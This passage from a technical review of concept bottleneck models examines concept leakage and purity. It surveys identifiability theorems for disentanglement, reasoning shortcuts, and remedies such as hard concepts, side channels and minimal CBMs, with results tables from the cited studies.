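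Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object to the assumption that labelled concepts are factors of variation. Black hair and wavy hair, for instance, have much in common, and an attribute such as attractiveness depends on many underlying factors. Their method, CoLiDR, first learns factors without labels and then combines them into labelled concepts. They compared it with GlanceNets and CBMs on task accuracy and concept error, not purity, and found only small differences on dSprites, 3dshapes and celebrity images.

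The differences were larger on photographs of animals with varied backgrounds. The CBM got 33% of the concepts wrong, compared with 36% for the best version of CoLiDR and 44% for the GlanceNet. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the CBM not being constrained to disentangle the concepts it learns. The CBM also had the highest task accuracy on these photographs, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders did worse because of the noise and the smaller training set. The good results for disentanglement on drawn images may therefore not carry over to the kinds of data people want to use concept models on.

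### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work has not settled which family is purer. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared concept-supervised networks with two autoencoders on two control tasks. In the first, one aircraft follows another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. In the second, a simulated racing car turns left, turns right or goes straight.

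Both supervised models add a concept layer to a network that can already do the task. CW-Net represents each concept with one number. CCW-Net, the researchers' own design, can use a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present, and its training penalises any effect of absent concepts on the output. The autoencoders are β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between parts of the code, and iVAE, which is not fully unsupervised because it learns from an additional observed variable.

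The evaluation used DCI and the share of the effect on the model's output that came from concepts that were present. If the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, this share would be 50% for the aircraft and 33% for the car.

| Method | DCI, aircraft | DCI, car | Effect from present concepts, aircraft | Effect from present concepts, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 0.999 | 0.863 | 94.5% | 89.8% |
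| CW-Net | 0.998 | 0.078 | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.072 | 0.047 | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| iVAE | 1.000 | 0.250 | 47.6% | 37.3% |

CW-Net's DCI was almost perfect on one task but only 0.078 on the car task, although it predicted at least 90% of the concepts correctly on both. When the researchers gave it 16 numbers per concept and kept the same labels, its DCI on the car task rose to 0.772. DCI therefore differed about as much among supervised models as it did between supervised models and disentanglement methods.

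The aircraft results also show how little DCI can reveal about a model's behaviour. iVAE had a perfect DCI score, yet its output depended on the concepts present no more than it would have if that dependence had been spread evenly, and its own concept predictions were right only about half the time. This can happen because DCI trains new predictors on the code, and these can find information about a concept outside the place assigned to it. Rountree and colleagues did not measure OIS or leakage, so their results don't show which of these methods was purest.

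Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured purity only for supervised models. Their unsupervised models mostly discover concepts in the features of large pretrained vision networks. Those concepts have no labels to compare them with, so the researchers scored the two groups on largely different measures. They defined purity as how much better a concept's true label agrees with its best-matching output than with its second-best. This measure has no baseline for correlated concepts, so if two concepts always occurred together, even a perfect model would score zero on both.

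On all three photograph datasets, models with hard values had higher purity than models with soft values or vectors, and almost no task leakage. One dataset had only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A predictor given the true concepts was right about 12% of the time there, and the hard models about 10%. The soft and vector models were right 71% to 75% of the time, so they must have used information beyond the concept labels.

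## Can any kind of supervision guarantee one factor per representation?

The experiments so far compared particular trained networks. Several theorems address which training information, in general, forces each part of a representation to correspond to one factor. Researchers call factors identifiable if the training data determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them or measuring them on another scale. Every positive result depends on assumptions, and some of those assumptions exclude the situations in which CBMs leak.

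### Without labels

Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone are not enough. Suppose that a bird's size and its darkness are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u₁ = (size + darkness)/√2 and u₂ = (darkness − size)/√2.

A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves with mean zero and variance one. But each mixes both factors. If size rises by 1 and darkness stays the same, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. A decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the bird, so a model based on u₁ and u₂ can generate exactly the same images as a model based on size and darkness.

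The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to mix them so that each mixed factor depends on every original one but the overall distribution stays the same. One way is to convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate them together, and convert back. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the original factors is entangled with respect to the mixed ones, and it's impossible to tell from the images which set is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

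This rules out a method that works on arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit, but their experiments suggest that standard autoencoders don't do so reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

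*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) obtains identifiability without labels by restricting the data. One of its assumptions is that every combination of factor values can occur. Factors such as altitude and temperature may be correlated, as long as there are exceptions such as a heated room at high altitude. This assumption rules out, for example, a 45-degree rotation of size and darkness. If each ranges from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. When one rotated quantity is at its largest value, the other can take only a single value, so some combinations cannot occur. More complicated mixtures can still map the square onto itself, so the paper also requires functional orthogonality, a constraint on how the factors affect the image.

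### Labels and pairs of images

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two properties, and labels guarantee only one. Their models have a generator that turns a code into an image and an encoder that recovers the code. One part of the code might be meant to represent size, for example.

- The part is *consistent* if, as long as it stays fixed, the size of the generated bird stays fixed too, whatever happens to the rest of the code.
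- The part is *restricted* if changing it alone changes nothing about the bird except its size.

Both properties also have an encoder version, which is closer to the question of purity. Encoder consistency means two images showing objects of the same size always get the same size code, however else the images differ. The size code then contains no information about the image beyond size, so it is minimal. Encoder restrictiveness means changing only the object's size leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

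Shu and colleagues proved that labels for a factor guarantee consistency, in both versions. Their model has to reproduce the joint distribution of images and labels, with its own code in place of the label. Since they also assume that every image reveals its factors exactly, the code must equal the label for every image. Pairs of images that have the same value of the factor also guarantee consistency, even if that value is unknown. Pairs labeled with which image has more of the factor guarantee it too.

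Pairs that differ in only one factor instead guarantee restrictiveness for that factor. The members of each pair share all the other factors, so the rest of the code, taken together, is consistent with those factors. For example, if the pairs differ only in size and the rest of the code fully determines everything else, then changing the size code can affect only size.

A counterexample in the paper shows that labels for one factor do not guarantee restrictiveness. In essence, the data are pictures of a round plate with an arrow, which can point in any direction, and a dot, which is equally likely to lie anywhere on the plate. Only the arrow's angle is labeled. A model could represent the angle correctly but record the dot's position relative to the arrow. If the arrow points right and the dot lies halfway to the right edge, changing only the angle code by 90 degrees makes the generator turn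 the arrow up and move the dot with it, halfway to the top edge. The model still matches the data perfectly, because rotating a uniform distribution over a round plate leaves it unchanged.

In this example the angle code is pure, but the unlabelled parts of the code change whenever the arrow turns. A purity test would miss this fault because the dot's position relative to the arrow, by itself, gives no information about the angle.

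Labelling every factor removes this freedom. Each part of the code is then consistent with its own factor, and Shu and colleagues prove that consistency for every factor implies restrictiveness for every factor. If some variation, such as the background, has no labels, the labelled factors still separate from one another, but changing the code for one of them may also change the background.

The guarantees allow the factors to be correlated, but they cover only combinations of factors that occur in the data. If black wings and black bills always occur together, as in an earlier example, even an encoder that uses only the bill satisfies the definition of consistency for wings.

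Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between consistency and restrictiveness in practice, across 864 models trained on the 3dshapes images. They trained each model for one of the two properties, on one or a few factors. Since the supervision didn't guarantee the correlation, they attribute it to the networks' inductive bias, their built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. They suspect the correlation has misled many researchers into thinking that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

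In theory, even weaker information can be enough. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for pairs of images that share at least one factor, it is enough to know how many factors changed, without knowing which. The weakly supervised autoencoders in the purity benchmark also learned from pairs with shared factors, yet their OIS was worse than that of autoencoders trained on single images. A guarantee about an ideal solution is therefore of little help in predicting how close an actual training run will come to it.

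These theorems don't apply directly to a CBM, because they concern models that match the distribution of the images. A CBM has no generator, and its training doesn't require the rest of the photograph to be recoverable from the code. Its label predictor also receives a probability, a logit or a vector, none of which has to equal the label. The theorem and the concept loss agree in the ideal case described earlier, where every photograph determines the label and the output matches it exactly.

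### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask what a representation needs for a person to be able to name its parts. They imagine someone with a knob for each concept, who watches the representation while turning one knob at a time. If a single part responds to the colour knob, the person can call that part "colour". A representation is aligned if it meets two requirements:

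1. Each part depends on one concept only. While that concept stays fixed, the part stays the same, apart from independent noise, even if somebody forcibly changes everything else.
2. As the concept increases, the part's average value either always rises or always falls.

The first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement. It resembles encoder consistency, but it also covers combinations that are rare or absent in the data, because it refers to forced changes. The second requirement makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. For example, a code that depended only on size but scrambled the order of the sizes would be disentangled but unreadable. An aligned representation may still contain duplicates, such as the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

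Alignment rules out leakage. Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much a concept representation improves predictions on a task that depends only on factors outside that representation. For example, a model might have one part for fur and another for tails, while the task is to tell cats from dogs by some other feature. To remove any natural correlation, they suppose that somebody sets this other feature independently of fur and tail. In an aligned model, the two parts depend only on fur, tail and independent noise, so they hold no information about the other feature and the leakage is zero.

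Zero leakage does not prove that the representation contains no outside information, although the researchers also argue for this converse. They say that the representation shares at least as much information with the task label as with the outside factors. The inequality they cite shows that it shares at most as much, because the label is computed from those factors. For example, a fur unit that also recorded which way the animal faces would have zero leakage on a task that doesn't involve direction.

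Alignment defines a goal but not a method for reaching it. Checking the first requirement takes images in which each concept varies while the others stay fixed, or a simulator that can produce them. Alignment also has to hold over the whole range of inputs the model will receive. If every shape in the training images is in the centre, a "shape" unit can be perfectly aligned there and still respond to position near the edges.

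The labels should also come from the person who will use the model, since a doctor and a patient may understand different concepts or attach different meanings to the same word. Crowd workers can't replace a medical specialist, and Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from online resources or language models can be incomplete or ambiguous. They estimate that matching a representation to ℓ yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, but only a number proportional to ℓ if the representation is aligned. For ten concepts, alignment could reduce the number from about a thousand to a few dozen at most.

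Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, take advantage of this by starting with a representation that another method has already disentangled, so that only the order and scale of its parts are unknown. They then use labels to match each part to a concept. For each concept, a regression predicts the label from all the parts, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant parts to zero. They prove that this finds the right part with high probability if the true relationship is strong enough. The error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labelled images, so four times as many labels halve it.

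The initial representation must therefore be perfectly disentangled before anyone adds a label. This requires special data, such as video or controlled changes to the scene, or assumptions about how the factors produce the image. The proof also requires the parts to be nearly uncorrelated. In the simplest version, with one number per part, no two parts may have a correlation above 1/14, or about 0.07. The wing and bill labels in the running example have a correlation of 0.6. Fokkema and colleagues also offer a more flexible estimator, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

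### Wrong concepts that fit the task

Concept labels are expensive, so some models learn concepts from task labels alone. Neuro-symbolic models, for instance, predict concepts with a neural network and derive the answer from them with logical rules. Such a model can get every answer right while predicting the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. A driving model might confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the rule is to stop for both.

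*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that also learn the rule, as a CBM does. Its main example is the task of predicting whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. A model can answer perfectly even if its encoder replaces every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1, so training on the task labels doesn't require it to distinguish a 2 from a 4.

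Learning the rule as well as the concepts allows more shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. These totals depend on the set-up. In a smaller case, the same encoder reads both digits, which run from 0 to 3. With a fixed rule, 32 encoders fit every answer, of which one is correct and 31 are shortcuts. With a learned rule, there are 55,296 shortcuts. Most of these differ only in how the rule treats concept values that the encoder never produces, so the number overstates the problem. Even so, 84 encoders can fit every answer when the rule is learned, and 60 of them merge different digits.

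The main theorem gives conditions under which task labels are enough. It assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that mixing two concept values that imply different answers never makes the label predictor more confident than the better of the two values does alone. Under these assumptions, if the task allows no shortcut in which the encoder and rule are both deterministic, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to reordering and renaming.

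Experiments with CBMs trained without concept labels agreed with the theorem. Bortolotti and colleagues measured concept quality with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect predictions. When the task was to add two digits, which allows no shortcuts, the CBM's concept score was 0.99. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the concept score fell to 0.09, although the task score was still 0.90. Another model, which was given the correct rule in advance, reached a concept score of only 0.43.

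Full concept labels eliminate the wrong encoders in this theory, but they don't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. A CBM was trained on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd followed by even, then tested on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

| Training information besides task labels | Task F1, familiar pairs | Task F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
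| True concepts supplied to the label predictor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels for the encoder | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The claim that full concept labels rule out wrong encoders is compatible with the evidence of leakage in CBMs, because the theory assumes unambiguous images and a perfect fit, and treats the encoder's output as a probability for each concept value. Almudévar and colleagues object that part of a representation can predict its concept and also encode other things. This objection still applies because the theory doesn't cover extra information in logits or vectors.

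Later work has looked for the tasks that allow shortcuts and for ways to remove them with little effort. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as those of odd-and-even arithmetic. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) starts from the position that when the data can't distinguish between several concept values, a model should spread its probability evenly over them. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a method that compares inputs with labelled prototypes raised the concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on a digit task with many shortcuts, using one labelled example per concept. Those scores show that the method predicted the concepts correctly, but they aren't evidence that the concept representations were pure.

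*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, comparing classes separates the concepts unique to one class from those in other classes. For example, if only one species in a dataset had a crest, a model could in principle separate the crest from other concepts without a crest label.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

In the table, "exact match" means that the generative model reproduces the training distribution perfectly and that all of its factors can be recovered from the image.

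| Supervision | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | Nothing, for arbitrary data | Independent factors |
| Images only, from restricted data | Identifiable factors | All combinations possible; functional orthogonality |
| Labels for one factor, or pairs that share it | Consistency for that factor | Exact match |
| Pairs that differ only in one factor | Restrictiveness for that factor | Exact match |
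| Labels for every factor | Consistency and restrictiveness for all | Exact match |
| Some labels for a disentangled representation | The right part for each concept, with high probability | Perfect disentanglement beforehand; nearly uncorrelated parts |
| Task labels only, in a concept model | The right concepts and rule, up to reordering and renaming | No shortcuts; unambiguous images; concepts determine the answer; no gain from hedging; perfect fit |
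| Labels for every concept, in a concept model | The right concept predictions, but not the right rule | Unambiguous images; perfect fit |

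## What can be added to the labels, and what does it cost?

The guarantees above need conditions that ordinary CBM training doesn't provide, so designers have added constraints. They narrow the path from the concepts to the label predictor, add a second path beside it, or add a penalty to the loss. None of these constraints can keep a model accurate on the task using only its concepts when the concept labels leave out something the task requires.

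### Passing on only yes or no

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez aimed to make hard CBMs as accurate as soft ones in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Their hard CBM trains the concept predictor and the label predictor independently, so the two cannot learn a shared code for passing extra information through the concepts.

At test time, their model draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no values at random according to the concept probabilities, instead of rounding them. It applies the label predictor to each set and averages the answers. Drawing is better for purity than rounding. In the hidden-wing example, the true wing label predicts a black bill with an AUC of 0.8, and the rounded value with an AUC of 0.9. A drawn value is "black" for 80% of the birds with black bills and 20% of the others, just like the true label, so its AUC is also 0.8 and it counts as pure.

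A single draw is right about a hidden wing only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for rounding, but averaging over many draws makes up for this in the final answer. Although the 200 draws together reveal the probability again, the label predictor processes them one at a time and was trained only on true labels, so it cannot have learned to use the probability as a signal. The argument also depends on the encoder's probabilities being accurate.

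The literature is not always clear on this remedy. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that Mahinpei and colleagues found significantly more leakage with hard values than with soft ones. But in the results with random concepts, soft values gave higher accuracy at every number of concepts, which suggests that soft values leak more.

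Hard CBMs tend to be less accurate than soft ones, and Havasi and colleagues attribute this to incomplete concept sets and to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose a photograph doesn't show clearly whether an animal has fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two separately gives both or neither half the time, and the label predictor was never trained on those combinations. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the photograph and the values already sampled. Once it has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero.

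The table shows their results for the bird photographs. Its middle column counts a photograph only if the model got all 112 attributes right.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

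Training time is a more likely explanation than leakage for the gap in concept accuracy on the birds between the soft independent model and the plain hard one. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. Havasi and colleagues blame leakage for the soft models' low concept accuracy, but it can't explain this gap, because both encoders learn from the concept labels alone with the same objective. On their other dataset, hospital records with 22 concepts such as "severe fever", the two models have identical concept accuracy. The row for λ = 0.01 is better evidence of leakage, since that model almost never gets every attribute right but still identifies the species 82% of the time.

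The two figures for the autoregressive model are nearly equal, perhaps because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels. Once the model has inferred a species, it can fill in all 112. That raises accuracy, but it also lets a predicted wing colour depend on the bill colour sampled before it. The model retains the correlations in its training data and could make errors on a bird that doesn't fit them.

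It is also slow. Compared with a soft CBM, it reportedly took about 4.6 hours rather than 53 minutes to train on the birds, and seven times as long to make a pass through the hospital data. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that it took 15 times as long as other CBMs to make predictions.

Their own model computes a joint bell curve for all the concept logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair, and draws yes-or-no values from it. Correcting one concept shifts the others according to the covariances. Species accuracy on the birds was 69.9%, compared with 69.2% for an autoregressive model and 67.7% for a plain hard CBM. The model predicts as fast as an ordinary CBM, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of concepts. For 112 attributes, the network must output 6,328 numbers per photograph to describe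 the covariances.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues train both halves of the model jointly, so the task loss again affects the encoder. But the encoder could encode a crest in a yes-or-no wing-colour value only by outputting the wrong colour for some birds, which training penalises far more than a small shift in a probability.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the bell curve with a hidden class and treats the concepts as independent within each class. When a user corrects a concept, the model can update the remaining ones exactly. An autoregressive model has to approximate this update because users don't correct concepts in the order the model predicts them.

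Kalampalikis and colleagues remove connections instead of rounding values. A designer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and the network masks every other link. In their clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". They argue that this reduces leakage without hard values. But the mask doesn't restrict what information a permitted value contains, so a soft "tops" value could still differ between T-shirts and pullovers.

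### A separate channel for the rest

A model with missing concepts could stay accurate if separate units carried the missing information. Adding unlabelled units does not reliably produce this separation. In the 2021 test, the labelled units still predicted the missing concept when an unlabelled unit was available. The task loss falls by the same amount whether the information reaches the label predictor through an unlabelled unit or a labelled one, so once it arrives by either route, moving it to the other does little to reduce the loss.

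Havasi and colleagues solve this by training the label predictor on the true concept labels plus a side channel, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no values that the network computes from the input. They used 100 of these values for the birds and 20 for the hospital data. The true labels carry no extra information, so the predictor has to get anything else it needs for the task from the side channel.

They then trained models on only some of the concepts. With the side channel, a hard model matched the accuracy of a leaky soft one. They could also average the channel out by using a small network to estimate its values from the concepts, and accuracy then dropped to that of a model without a channel. The difference is what the concepts lack. They express it as a completeness score,

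I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

which is the share of the available information about the task label Y that the concept labels C contain, where X is the photograph. A score of 1 means that the photograph has nothing to add.

When a model has a side channel, part of its answer can no longer be explained in terms of concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure the size of that part with a sidechannel independence score, which is the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. They count concept embedding models as side-channel models too, because the vectors pass on unlabeled information. For a test set of 1,000 examples, they give a margin of error of 2 points, but the bound they cite gives 4.3.

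Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts fully determined the answer. In one such task, the models added two handwritten digits, and the digits were the concepts. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the channel. With a flexible label predictor, models trained with the penalty stopped using the channel for addition and lost no accuracy.

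A linear label predictor cannot compute the sum from the concepts, so those models were either accurate but wholly dependent on the channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. In a linear model that predicted whether celebrities looked young, the penalty moved most of the weight from the channel to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

The score is reliable only if the concept values are clean. Applying the penalty to a jointly trained soft model could move information from the side channel into the concept values, where the score would no longer detect it.

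*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways to separate the side channel from the concepts. Debot and Marra object that keeping the concepts' information out of the channel does not otherwise reduce the model's use of the channel, and that doing so harms accuracy when the channel has to make up for a simple label predictor.

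### Penalising the excess

The most direct remedy is to add the missing term to the loss. The minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues minimises

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses) + γ × (sum of the excess penalties).

Each unit computes a mean from the photograph and outputs that mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The concept label sets a target for the mean, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The excess penalty is half the squared distance between the mean and its target, in nats. If every mean equaled its target, the output would depend only on the label and the noise, and the representation would be minimal.

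In the crest example, suppose the wing unit's mean is 3.5 for black-winged birds with a crest and 2.5 for those without. Each is 0.5 from the target, so the penalty is 0.125 nats. Because of the noise, the output carries only about 0.11 nats of information about the crest. In general, the average penalty is at least the excess information I(Z; X | C), and that information can reduce the task loss by at most the same amount. When the photographs determine the concepts, leaking therefore no longer lowers the total loss once γ reaches 1, apart from small effects of the noise. The concept loss gives no such protection. In the earlier example, leaking through logits lowered the total loss until λ passed 28,000.

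To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels of some factors and checked whether the representations still contained information about those factors. They compared two classifiers, as Makonnen and colleagues did, but had them predict a withheld factor instead of the task label. One classifier received only the true concepts, and the other also received the representation. The uncertainty reduction ratio is the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, divided by the factor's entropy. It is 0% if the representation adds no information about the factor beyond the true concepts and 100% if it removes all uncertainty about the factor.

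The task for both the robotic-arm images (MPI3D) and 3dshapes (also called Shapes3D) was to name the object's shape. The withheld task-related factors were the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the floor and wall colours in 3dshapes. The researchers removed images until the concepts and the task-related factors together determined the shape. For the three photograph datasets, of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), birds and animals, they withheld some of the attributes. The table gives the average ratio for task-related factors. The three values of γ were 1, 3 and 5 for the computer-controlled images, and lower for the photographs.

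| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 25.2% | 47.1% | 18.1% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3% | 21.8% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
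| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 0.2% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Concept labels removed some of the withheld information from the MPI3D and 3dshapes representations, but none from the bird representations, where the CBM and the ordinary network are both at 3.8%. The minimal CBM still had some leakage on MPI3D at weights of 1 and 3, contrary to the calculation above. Either training did not reach the optimum, or the code scales the penalty differently from the formula.

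The ratios for MPI3D and 3dshapes may partly reflect an indirect effect. An object's shape is visible in the image, so a network may have encoded the shape itself. Because the researchers had removed some images, shape also helped predict the floor colour.

This complication does not arise for factors unrelated to the task. For these, the ratio on 3dshapes was 42.7% in the ordinary network, 40.9% in the concept embedding model and 20.6% in the CBM. On MPI3D, the figures were 11.3%, 15.5% and 7.4%, in the same order. A CBM can thus retain information that is useless for both the concepts and the task, since its loss has no penalty to prevent this. The minimal CBM has such a penalty, and its ratio was 0.0% at every γ because nothing else in the loss offset the penalty.

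The next table shows what the remedy does to task accuracy.

| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
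| Minimal CBM, high γ | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

Accuracy on 3dshapes falls from 100% to 30.1% because the labelled concepts carry little information about which of the four shapes an image shows, not because the method is defective. A minimal representation gives the label predictor no more information than the concept labels would, so the predictor can't be more accurate than the best guess from the true concepts. The bird attributes that kept their labels still narrow down the species well, so accuracy there falls by only about four points.

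The autoregressive and stochastic models lose as much on MPI3D and 3dshapes, although the first table shows that their representations contain plenty of withheld information. Almudévar and colleagues explain that these models discard the extra information only after the representation, when they convert the scores to yes or no. A person who inspects the scores therefore still sees impure values, even though the models' answers do not use the extra information.

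Removal was only partial on photographs. With the highest γ, the ratio on CIFAR-10 fell only from the CBM's 18.5% to 17.6%, and the drop on the birds, from 3.8% to 2.4%, is within about one or two standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the encoder's capacity limits the result. Another reason is that the penalty favours the same impurity as the concept loss when a photograph leaves a concept uncertain. In the hidden-wing example, the average penalty is lowest when the unit's mean is 1.8 if the bill is black and −1.8 if it is not, so the unit still reveals the bill. A mean of 0 for both would hide the bill but raise the average penalty from 2.88 to 4.5 nats. Uncertain concepts may be common on CIFAR-10, where the models predicted only about 85% of the concept labels correctly.

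The strictest setting barely affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. But somebody has to choose γ, and in practice the ratio can't be computed because the withheld factors have no labels. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using OIS as a guide instead, because it needs only the concept labels. Across their models, its rank correlation with the ratio ranged from 0.66 on the animals to 0.90 on MPI3D.

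### Penalising all information about the input

In 2026, Galliamov and colleagues tried a broader penalty, on I(Z; X), which is all the information a concept representation carries about the photograph. This includes information about the concept's own label, so the objective also rewards accurate predictions of the concepts and the task label. They added the penalty to six families of CBM, testing hard and soft models in more than one training regime. The table shows some of their bird results without and with the version of the penalty that estimates I(Z; X) directly. For the middle column, they removed the half of the concepts that contributed most to predicting the species.

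| Model | OIS, all concepts | OIS, half removed | Species accuracy, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.7% → 2.0% | 16.3% → 13.2% | 70.8% → 72.6% |
| Hard, joint | 4.3% → 2.6% | 15.7% → 12.5% | 65.0% → 65.5% |
| Hard, independent | 3.8% → 3.7% | 14.3% → 14.0% | 64.4% → 69.1% |
| Autoregressive | 3.9% → 2.7% | 14.2% → 11.1% | 76.1% → 77.4% |
| Probabilistic | 4.3% → 2.6% | 16.0% → 13.1% | 71.8% → 73.4% |

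Impurity fell in every row and accuracy rose. On the animal photographs, the effect on accuracy was small and mixed. Galliamov and colleagues attribute the gains to concepts that hold less irrelevant information, but two of their own results weaken that explanation. The plain CBMs compressed the photographs more than the penalised ones did, so the penalty did not reduce total information in those models. The hard independent model gained the most accuracy although its OIS barely changed, so greater purity can't explain its improvement.

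The objective also rewards information about the task label, whether or not it comes from the concepts. OIS does not test where this information comes from. The penalty may therefore reduce leakage between concepts without reducing task leakage.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values with independent training | Signals in graded values | Mistakes that depend on other concepts; impure scores before the cut | Accuracy, if concepts are missing or correlated |
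| Autoregressive model | Signals in graded values; impossible combinations | Reliance on correlations in the training data | About five times the training time on the birds; slow predictions |
| Stochastic model | Signals in graded values | The same correlations; an encoder exposed to the task loss | Memory that grows with the square of the number of concepts |
| Masked links | Influence of concepts the designer rules out | Extra information in the permitted concepts | Expert knowledge of the links |
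| Free units without labels | Nothing reliably | The missing concept in the labelled units | Little |
| Side channel beside hard concepts | The need to leak what the labels lack | An unexplained part of the answer | Interpretability |
| Penalty on side-channel use | Needless reliance on the channel | Any impurity in the concept values | Accuracy, if the concepts or the label predictor fall short |
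| Minimal CBM | All measured excess on MPI3D and 3dshapes | Half or more of it on photographs | 70 points of accuracy on 3dshapes, 4 on the birds |
| Penalty on all input information | Part of the impurity that OIS detects | Possibly task leakage | No accuracy on the birds; small, mixed changes on the animals |

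## Does impurity harm interventions and explanations?

Removing impurity can greatly reduce accuracy, so it matters whether impurity does any harm. Critics of leakage mainly argue that correcting one concept may disturb others, and that a user who reads the concept scores can't work out how the model reached its answer.

The wing unit that also signals a crest shows how impurity can harm both interventions and explanations. For black-winged birds, it outputs 1.0 if there is a crest and 0.95 if there is none. Suppose a user looks at a black-winged bird without a crest and confirms that the wings are black, which sets the unit to 1. The model had already predicted the wing color correctly, but the label predictor now receives the signal for a crest and predicts the wrong species. The original predictions were also hard to understand, because the model assigned two birds with nearly identical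 wing scores to different species.

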